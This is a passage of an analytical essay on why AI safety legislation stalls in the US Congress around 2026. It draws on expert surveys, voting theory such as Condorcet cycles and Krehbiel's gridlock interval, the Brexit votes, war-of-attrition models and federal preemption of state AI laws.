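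People who put resilience first may see a restriction on publishing model weights as a danger in itself, because it takes tools away from the people who defend hospitals and banks and makes everyone more dependent on a few large providers. People who mainly fear a rival could argue for or against the restriction. Publishing the weights gives the rival a finished model, but withholding them may leave the rest of the world to build on the rival's models.

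Even people who share the same fear can disagree about policy. Rinehart described about a dozen meetings with people new to AI policy, nearly all of whom were motivated mainly by existential risk. Some thought open source made that risk worse, while others saw it as a useful corrective. Rinehart favoured it as part of the search for safe systems. In the same article, he noted that J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both supported open source because they wanted more competition.

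The danger of openly releasing a capable model depends largely on whether the additional people who get it are mostly attackers or mostly defenders, and on how fast the defenders can act. This could change as models improve, so a legislator could consistently support open release today and oppose it for a later model. Legislators would still have to agree on which models should not be released openly.

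### What experts fear and what they would support

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners about the dangers of AI and possible remedies. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed their survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

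When respondents chose their top three threats, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation and 39% the gradual surrender of human agency to AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, which is very high for a threat that most of them left out of their top three. But the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, so the median represents few of the respondents well.

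They differed just as much about how much risk is tolerable. The survey asked what chance of an AI-caused catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the actual risk at or above their own limit. But that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents.

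Specific prohibitions drew much more agreement. About 96% wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to stop AI from independently starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Even the least popular proposal, a red line against AI in mass surveillance, had 52% support. Legislators have made some progress on the most popular one. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out a proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting as well.

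AI researchers can also agree that a risk is serious while having different harms in mind. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automation would amplify every other risk, and in 17 that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power, and six the loss of jobs or human relevance.

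The researchers were divided over red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. Another feared that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be of use. Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations. The disagreement is still informative, because people who agreed on the most serious risk could not agree on whether to set red lines.

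Experts also disagree about which institution should act. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* reports an older poll of computer science professors at leading American universities, in which 37% preferred a new federal department, 22% a global body or treaty and 16% Congress. CFR, the American foreign policy institute, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035 and reported that they disagreed on almost everything, though more than 80% expected fragmented governance. Only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology.

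### When people dislike the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists, or that it is serious, because they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. This tendency, called solution aversion, reverses the order assumed in the argument that recognition leads to agreement, in which people first accept a danger and then choose a remedy.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested the idea in four studies, some correlational and some experimental. In one experiment, American participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Some saw a policy that emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others saw one that emphasised the free market and green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans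 who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who saw the market policy. Democrats' belief did not depend on which policy they saw.

The effect also appears among liberals. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, participants with liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down how common the break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

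The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the exact figures deserve little weight. For instance, if 30 Republicans had read each version of the climate policy, the 33-point difference would have had a 95% margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the true effect could have been anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, extended the finding in four experiments. They paired a liberal or a conservative remedy with issues on which the two parties did not differ, and participants then began to divide along party lines over how important those issues were. Some played the problem down because they disliked the remedy, and others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy. Two of the three researchers had run the 2014 studies, so this is not an independent replication. The experiments also measured how much an issue mattered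 to people, which is not quite the same as whether they believed a factual claim.

If the effect carries over to AI, people can become less convinced of the danger when somebody proposes a specific action. A legislator who readily called AI "serious" in general may start to doubt the danger once the proposed response is a new federal department. Trump's "hoax" post fits this pattern, since it came two days after Amodei published a plan to slow AI down, but we can't tell from one case whether the plan prompted the post.

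AI regulation may not yet put off one political side the way carbon taxes do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences published in July, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, and that political ideology made no difference. Evidence from Kafka and colleagues suggests this could change quickly if one party adopts a particular policy as its own.

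### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can support the same law even if they disagree about why it is needed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a particular outcome and leave open the deeper reasons for it. For example, some people want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature and others because it might yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same protection. Similarly, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 did not agree on where rights come from.

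Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They worried about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the long-term risks of very advanced systems. They argued that the two groups could set their dispute aside where it is hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both have reasons to limit AI-generated disinformation. Stix and Maas also thought policymakers would be more likely to listen to one community with a joint proposal than to rival interest groups.

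The best test so far came from two groups whose views are much further apart than those of most legislators. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and some of the people who wrote "AI 2027" published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and had found surprisingly few. They agreed that governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better protection. They also agreed that governments should build up their own technical expertise and watch for rapid AI progress taking place in secret, and that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

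The statement takes no position on a ban, a pause or open-weight models. Its signatories disagree about what to do if AI becomes much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI even if alignment is imperfect, while "AI 2027" predicts that those controls will fail against superhuman systems.

An agreement of this kind can work when each group, on its own assumptions, prefers the measure to the status quo. The table gives a rough judgement of how well several measures meet this condition.

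| Measure | Control is impossible for now | Control needs time and testing | AI is a normal technology | A rival's lead is the greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on any nuclear use | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Government expertise and testing capacity | Support as a first step | Support | Support | Support |
| Disclosure and independent audits | Support as a first step | Support | Support | Support if secrets stay safe |
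| Limits on releasing open weights | Support | Support for the strongest models | Oppose | Divided |
| Power to pause AI research | Too weak | Support | Mostly oppose | Oppose unless the rival pauses too |
| Ban on superintelligence | Support | Mostly oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

The measures with broad support mostly produce information or prevent AI from making a decision that few people want it to make. The other measures would take something from developers that at least one group thinks they should keep, and the groups will still disagree about that even if they don't discuss their reasons.

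Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about a halt. They point out that it would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who do not fear misalignment might support it. But most of those people could get what they want from a less drastic measure. In *The AI Safety Majority*, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. A coalition for a halt could shrink in the same way if somebody offered its members a milder law.

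An agreement on audits leaves part of the dispute unresolved. An auditor checking whether a model can help with biological weapons will run different tests from one looking for signs that it is escaping control, so the drafters have to decide which danger to test for, or pay for both sets of tests. They also have to decide what follows from a bad result. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noted that no framework exists for deciding how to act on a warning sign of lost control. Stix and Maas warned of a related failure, in which the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible" development, and so neither argue honestly about their differences nor produce a usable rule. The White House accord comes close to this failure because it left its audit standards open.

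Stix and Maas also expected such agreements to be brittle if AI changed quickly. The signatories of the 2025 statement thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts, that forecast failed within ten months, when an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Faster progress may bring the two camps closer, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would no longer apply if AI matched top humans at nearly everything within a decade. It could also lead the "AI 2027" team to conclude that transparency is no longer enough.

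Agreement is also harder because people consider where a measure might lead. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between states. Supporters of a ban can therefore vote for disclosure now, but opponents of a ban have a reason to vote against disclosure even if they would not otherwise object to it.

People can therefore support the same measure for different reasons, so a limited set of actions does not depend on the argument's first premise, that everyone fears the same thing. Those actions still depend on the other premises. Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents could all support the FRONTIER Act's duty to publish safety frameworks, but the bill still lost allies over state laws.

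## Why a majority for action may contain no majority for any one action

On 27 March 2019 the British House of Commons voted on eight plans for leaving, or not leaving, the European Union, and rejected all eight. It had already rejected the government's withdrawal agreement twice. Members voted 400 to 160 against leaving without an agreement, so a large majority wanted something else, but no alternative had a majority either. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* gives the results.

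| Plan | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without an agreement | 160 | 400 |
| "Common Market 2.0": stay in the single market, with a customs arrangement | 188 | 283 |
| Stay in the single market but outside a customs union | 65 | 377 |
| Negotiate a permanent customs union | 264 | 272 |
| The Labour Party's plan for close economic ties | 237 | 307 |
| Cancel withdrawal if the only alternative is to leave without an agreement | 184 | 293 |
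| Hold a referendum on any agreement | 268 | 295 |
| Seek temporary trade preferences if there is no withdrawal agreement | 139 | 422 |

The ballot let MPs support as many plans as they liked, according to The Spectator. They cast 1,505 votes in favour, or about 2.4 for each of the roughly 640 MPs entitled to vote. The customs union would have passed if five of its opponents had changed sides.

On 1 April the Commons tried again with four plans that the Speaker had chosen from a longer list, as The London Economic reported. The customs union lost by 273 votes to 276, a referendum by 280 to 292, Common Market 2.0 by 261 to 282, and a plan to cancel withdrawal if necessary by 191 to 292. The referendum and the customs union won the most votes, and they were compatible, since voters could have had a referendum on an agreement that included a customs union. But several MPs who wanted a referendum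 voted against the customs union, and two of them could have reversed the result by switching sides.

On 14 March, MPs had voted by 412 to 201 to delay withdrawal, according to TheyWorkForYou's *UK Withdrawal from the European Union* (2019). Without a delay, the law would have taken Britain out of the EU with no agreement, the outcome that 400 of them opposed. The deadlock ended only after a general election in December gave the government a majority for a revised agreement. Congress faces no such deadline on AI. If it rejects every AI bill, the existing rules stay in force.

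Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, reported that Congress was similarly divided in September 2026. Even the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee split those calling for action. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI favoured the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

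### A cycle among three measures

A majority can be inconsistent even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size, and all three prefer any action on AI to none. They rank the possible actions differently:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disclosure | Testing | Pause | No action |
| B | Testing | Pause | Disclosure | No action |
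| C | Pause | Disclosure | Testing | No action |

Bloc A wants to burden developers as little as possible. Bloc B wants someone to check the models, and would rather stop development than rely on what companies publish. Bloc C wants to stop development, and thinks an official test would only legitimise dangerous models.

Now let the legislature vote on the measures two at a time:

- Disclosure beats testing, because A and C prefer it.
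- Testing beats a pause, because A and B prefer it.
- A pause beats disclosure, because B and C prefer it.

Each measure loses to another by two to one, so no measure is the majority's choice over all the others. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They happen because a different pair of blocs makes up the majority in each vote.

The order of the votes then decides the result. If the legislature first compares disclosure with testing, disclosure wins but then loses to a pause. If it first compares testing with a pause, testing wins but then loses to disclosure. As long as everyone votes honestly, the measure that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the law.

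Cycles are probably not very common. If every possible ranking is equally likely, a large assembly choosing among three options has about a 9% chance of a cycle. The chance falls to zero if all members rank the options by how close they are to their own preferred level of strictness. Bloc C breaks that pattern by ranking disclosure, the mildest measure, above testing, the middle one. If C reversed those two, testing would beat both other measures and the cycle would disappear.

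Nobody has published such rankings for members of Congress, so a cycle over AI is possible but unproven. The Brexit votes don't show a cycle either, because MPs voted on each plan separately and never chose between two of them.

### Why a cycle does not by itself prevent action

All three blocs prefer every measure to the status quo, so whichever measure survives the earlier rounds will beat "no action" unanimously in the last one. The blocs may disagree about which law to pass, and the losers may try to reopen the question next year, but one will pass. A cycle can explain why the choice between measures is arbitrary or unstable, but it can't by itself explain why nothing passes.

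Blocs may vote down their second choice because they hope to get their first. Suppose the legislature votes on each measure separately, as the Commons did, and each bloc supports only its favourite. Every measure then fails by two to one, although everybody would have preferred any of them to none.

Whether a bloc should hold out for its first choice depends on how likely that choice is to pass later. Suppose each bloc values its first choice at 100, its second at 60 and no action at 0, and that rejecting the second choice will lead either to the first choice or to nothing. Holding out then makes sense only if the first choice has more than a 60% chance of passing. If only one of the three measures can pass, their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most one bloc can be right to hold out. But all three may hold out if each overestimates its own chances.

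Delay gives a bloc less reason to hold out for its favourite law. If AI is advancing so quickly that the law would be worth only 70 by the time it passed, the bloc would need about an 86% chance of passing it to make waiting worthwhile. A legislator who expects the bloc to gain seats at the next election may think its chances are that high.

Alternatively, somebody who prefers the status quo may be able to block a change even if the blocs agree completely on which change to make.

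### Veto players and the gridlock interval

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory around this possibility in *Veto Players* (2002). A proposal can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it, so fewer changes are usually possible when there are more veto players or their views are further apart. But if two veto players want different levels of strictness, adding a third whose view lies between theirs blocks nothing that both would have accepted.

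Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the United States in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). His model places policies and politicians on one scale and assumes that each politician prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. In a hypothetical scale for AI, 0 means no rules, 10 means a complete ban, and the existing rules are at 3. The median legislator, with half the legislature on either side, is at 5, and the president is at 1.

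The model also includes the legislator whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto. Overriding a lenient president's veto takes two-thirds of the members, so supporters of a stricter law have to win over everyone in the strictest two-thirds. The most lenient member of that group has the deciding vote. In the model, that member's position is 2.

| Politician | Position | Policies at least as good as the status quo of 3 |
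|---|---|---|
| President | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Member who decides an override | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Median legislator | 5 | 3 to 7 |

A bill at 4 would please the median legislator and pass with a majority. The president would veto it, because it is three points from his position and the status quo is only two. An override would fail, because the bill is two points from the member whose vote decides the override and the status quo is only one. The president would support a bill to loosen the rules to 2, but the median legislator would vote it down.

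The rules therefore stay at 3. They would also stay unchanged anywhere else between 2 and 5, a range that Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval. The Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate widens the interval at the strict end, because a simple majority cannot loosen rules that it finds slightly too strict.

Greater alarm does not necessarily help. Suppose that a new incident persuades every politician to move 0.9 points towards stricter rules. The deciding member is now at 2.9, still below the status quo, so nothing passes even though everyone takes the danger more seriously than before. Once that member's position $v$ rises above the status quo $q$, the strictest bill that can survive a veto is at

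$$b = 2v - q,$$

as long as the median legislator does not want to stop at a milder one. A shift of 1.5 points would put $v$ at 3.5 and allow a law at 4. The law can thus stay the same for a long time while opinion moves, and then change fairly quickly.

The formula also shows why legislators might refuse a weak compromise. With the politicians in their original positions and no existing rules, a bill at 4 could survive a veto, since the deciding member would be indifferent between 4 and 0 and would accept anything slightly milder. If Congress had first passed a modest law at 3, it could not then pass a stricter one. Legislators who reject a "light-touch" bill may therefore be thinking ahead rather than stubborn, although they risk ending up with nothing.

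The model is simple, and AI policy does not fit neatly on one scale. Trump had said he favoured kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He might be close to 1 on a pause but well above the status quo on an off switch that companies control.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

The November election moved the median member of each chamber towards stricter rules, probably by a good deal, but did not move the president. Democrats will have 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana races going to runoffs on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026).

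The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they will need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 30. The Senate would be harder, because they would have to persuade a quarter of its Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House. Congress has overridden only about 7% of vetoes in which the president returned a bill with objections.

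Getting four Republican senators to end debate looks feasible, because four who will still be in the Senate (Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune) had proposed or negotiated an AI safety measure by September. But they may not all support the same measure.

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, since the Senate sets its own procedures. They would then no longer need four Republican votes, but Trump could still use his veto, so the change would only help with a bill he was willing to sign.

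He may be willing to sign some legislation. Shortly before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). However, he has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. A law that bans or pauses its development is therefore very unlikely while he is president.

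Democrats may be less united than the table assumes. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence as the first item on the agenda, MeriTalk reported. Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation. A bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who rejects it as too weak or too strong.

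The FRONTIER Act may soon face this trade-off. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, was then rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The new version could pass the House easily. It would be closer to what the median member wants, but further from what would be acceptable to the members whose votes decide a veto override.

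### Which committee should handle AI

A bill normally has to get through a committee before the full chamber votes on it, and a committee can stop the bill by ignoring it. AI affects the work of many committees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) notes that the House Judiciary Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name. A sponsor's choice of agency to enforce a law helps determine which committees will claim jurisdiction over the bill. Lieu's proposal relies on Homeland Security, so it would interest a different set of chairs from a proposal that relies on the Commerce Department.

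Hickenlooper proposed a new select committee on AI to bring the discussion together. He withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader and asked for a "day one plan for responsible regulation". Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Cruz, whose Commerce Committee could have lost responsibility for AI, said that it "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer had not taken a side when Democrats re-elected him on 1 December.

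The House was having the same dispute. Lau and colleagues reported that Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, did not rule out a select panel in October, but that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one in November to protect their own committees' authority. Republicans had a similar dispute when they ran the House. In February 2025, Obernolte wanted a select committee and said that existing committees were resisting because they feared he would "steal their jurisdiction away", according to Axios (2025).

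Any of these chairs can object without doubting the danger. A chair who thinks AI is the most important subject in Congress has even more reason to want to write the law.

A new committee might not speed up legislation. If it took over the power to write AI bills, it could replace several committees that can block a bill with one. If the old committees kept their powers, it would add another veto player. If it had no power to write bills, it could only hold hearings and publish advice, which Congress has already tried. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, and a House task force published a legislative plan that December. Neither led to a federal law on the safety of frontier models.

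If 218 House members sign a discharge petition, they can bring a bill to the floor even if a committee is blocking it. Democrats will have more than enough members to do this, but those who sign will be defying a chair from their own party, who may decide whether their other bills advance.

### The case for vetoes

Obstacles to legislation also stop bad laws. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto on this ground in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788), arguing that the benefit of preventing many bad laws outweighed the harm of losing a few good ones. He thought legislatures were more likely to err by passing too much in haste than by passing too little. Paul made much the same point about a kill switch bill that the Senate had barely discussed.

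James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this as a trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more votes a decision requires, the less likely a majority is to seriously harm everyone else, but the longer the decision takes to reach. They concluded that no single threshold is right for every subject. A high threshold makes sense where a bad decision would do great harm and waiting would do little.

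AI increases the risks on both sides of this trade-off. A poorly drafted law could cripple a useful industry or give a government dangerous powers, and once in force it would be as hard to change as any other status quo. On the earlier scale, a president at 1 could not repeal a mistaken law at 5, because the median legislator would refuse. Waiting is also harmful if developers release a model that nobody can recall.

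The case for vetoes is therefore strong for measures that are drastic and hard to undo, and fairly weak for disclosure or a small testing programme. An expiry date can make a doubtful law less risky, since Congress does not need a new majority to repeal it. But opponents can also end an effective law by blocking its renewal.

### How such deadlocks end

Presidents still sign important laws when the other party controls one or both chambers of Congress. David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), counted 267 major laws between 1946 and 1990. Congress passed about 12 in each two-year term under divided control, and about 13 when one party controlled the White House and both chambers. The parties have since moved much further apart, so the comparison may be too hopeful for 2027.

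Someone who controls the agenda can break a deadlock between the three blocs. If the Speaker put only testing to a vote and said that no other AI bill would follow that year, blocs A and C would have no reason to hold out, and all three would vote for it. The blocs must believe this, and the Speaker must be willing to give up other options. In the Commons, MPs had little reason to settle for a second choice on 27 March, because they knew that another round of votes was likely.

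Whoever controls the agenda still faces the president's veto, but can give him a reason not to use it by putting something he wants in the same bill. Suppose moving the AI rules from 3 to 4 leaves the president one point worse off, but the bill also contains something he values at two points. He gains by signing. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats look for ways to match their proposals to the legislative framework that the White House published in March. The framework asked Congress, among other things, to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship. Daniels also warned that matching the framework may be hard to combine with a law that satisfies the Democrats' own voters.

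One package was already moving through the old Congress. Crowell & Moring reported that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change the federal permit process and direct regulators to protect households from the costs of powering data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the vote only opened the way to amendments, and far more legislators worry about household electricity costs than about runaway AI.

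Must-pass bills work because failing to pass them would have serious consequences. Congress has to pass 12 spending bills every year to keep the government running, and it passes a defence bill almost as reliably. The only veto it overrode in Trump's first term was of a defence bill, which he had rejected partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13, with most Republicans in each chamber voting to override. In late 2026 members of both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the new defence bill.

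An unpopular addition can still fail, as it did in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a freeze on state AI laws out of a budget package. Leaders also avoid additions that might endanger the whole bill, and both chambers have rules against writing new policy into spending bills, although they often waive them. A testing programme at the Energy Department needs money, so it would fit quite easily into a spending bill. A power to shut models down would be much harder to add, and Trump might accept a government shutdown rather than sign a bill containing a ban.

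## Disputes over who pays and who decides

Legislators who agree on a measure can still delay it for months while they argue about who bears its costs. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained this kind of delay as a war of attrition. They argued that governments let ruinous deficits and inflation continue, even when everyone agrees that taxes have to rise, because each group waits for another to accept the larger share of the taxes.

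### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose two parties both want an AI law, and each loses 1 unit for every month without one. If they settle, the party that gives in on the terms loses 10 units and the other loses only 4. Both gain from settling, since even a loss of 10 is smaller than the loss from eleven more months of deadlock. But each would lose 6 less if the other gave in first.

Waiting another month costs a party 1. Let $p$ be the chance that its rival gives in during that month, and suppose the party will otherwise give in itself. Waiting is then the better choice if

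$$1 + 4p + 10(1-p) < 10,$$

which is true when $p$ is above one in six, or about 17%. A party can reasonably take that bet month after month. If its rival gives in after three months, the winner has paid 7 in all and the loser 13. After six months the winner has paid 10, as much as if it had given in on the first day. It may still hold out longer, because it can't recover what it has already lost.

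The contest lasts only because neither party knows how much the delay hurts the other. Alesina and Drazen show that if everyone knew which side was suffering more, that side would give in at once. In the example, both lose 1 a month, but each may suspect that its rival is losing 3 and is about to give up. Each month the rival holds out makes this less likely, until one party decides the chance is too small to justify waiting.

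A crisis can end the contest by raising the cost of delay. If waiting costs a party 3 a month, it should wait only if there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will give in within the month. If waiting costs 6 or more, it should never wait. The party may then accept terms that it rejected earlier. The French government's successful programme of 1926 was much like one that had failed in 1924, and Israel's government had previously rejected many parts of its 1985 plan. These cases inspired the model, so they do not test it independently.

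Sharing the costs equally also ends the contest, because neither party would gain by waiting if each bore a cost of 7. Anything that makes the deadlock easier to live with prolongs it, as happened in countries that softened the effects of inflation by tying wages to prices. The White House accord could also prolong the deadlock if it makes the lack of an AI law seem more tolerable.

The model fits AI imperfectly because the people who would suffer most from a dangerous AI system are mostly not in the negotiations. A company that earns money under the existing rules may lose nothing from delay, and then even a small chance of better terms is worth waiting for.

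### When people cannot tell whether they will lose

Uncertainty about who will pay can also defeat a measure that would benefit most people. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this can happen even when everyone is rational and indifferent to risk.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, and 49 of them know they will gain. Of the other 51, ten will gain and 41 will lose, all by the same amount, but none of them knows which group they are in. If each gain or loss is worth 1, each of the 51 expects

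$$\frac{10 - 41}{51} \approx -0.61$$

and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although 59 people would have gained from it.

The same uncertainty can cause voters to adopt a reform that most of them later regret, but they can then repeal it. If they reject a good reform, they never find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. They note that businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its firmest defenders.

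Ciccone (2004), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argued that reforms may be more likely to last than the original model suggests. Once a reform is in force, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it. A law requiring audits of AI developers would probably gain support this way from the new auditing firms.

The 59 winners could in principle compensate all 41 losers by giving up about 70% of their gains. But once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority and can break any promise to pay. An offer of compensation will not persuade voters who foresee this.

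Companies that build products on frontier models are in much the same position as the 51. Audits might reassure these companies' customers, or might delay the models the companies depend on. A growing developer can't be sure whether a new rule will restrain only its larger rivals or eventually apply to it too. Nobody has counted these companies, so it is unclear whether they are numerous or influential enough to defeat a bill.

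Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by saying precisely whom a law covers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its audit requirement applies to developers with revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Most companies can tell at once that they fall below those thresholds. It is much harder to predict which state laws a federal bill would displace.

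### Federal rules and state rules

In disputes over preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, the parties argue about who will make the rules as well as who will pay for them. The federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more of developers than Congress does, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress required one audit a year, a state could require two only under a floor.

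Congress first considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, with almost nothing to replace them. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. House Republicans meanwhile planned to put a ban into the annual defence bill, Common Dreams reported.

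Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration could still sue, withhold money and apply political pressure. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

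In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Trahan and Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws while imposing serious federal duties. They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act's requirements a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum.

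| Proposal | State rules that would give way | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Nearly all rules specific to AI, for ten years | Almost none |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any that federal lawyers persuade a court to strike down | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Any that conflict with a light national standard | For Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
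| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Much the same, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only those less protective than the federal law | The July duties, with more reporting and audits |

Over sixteen months the proposals moved a long way towards the states' position. This does not necessarily mean that supporters of preemption have given in, because different people made the first and last offers, and Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes.

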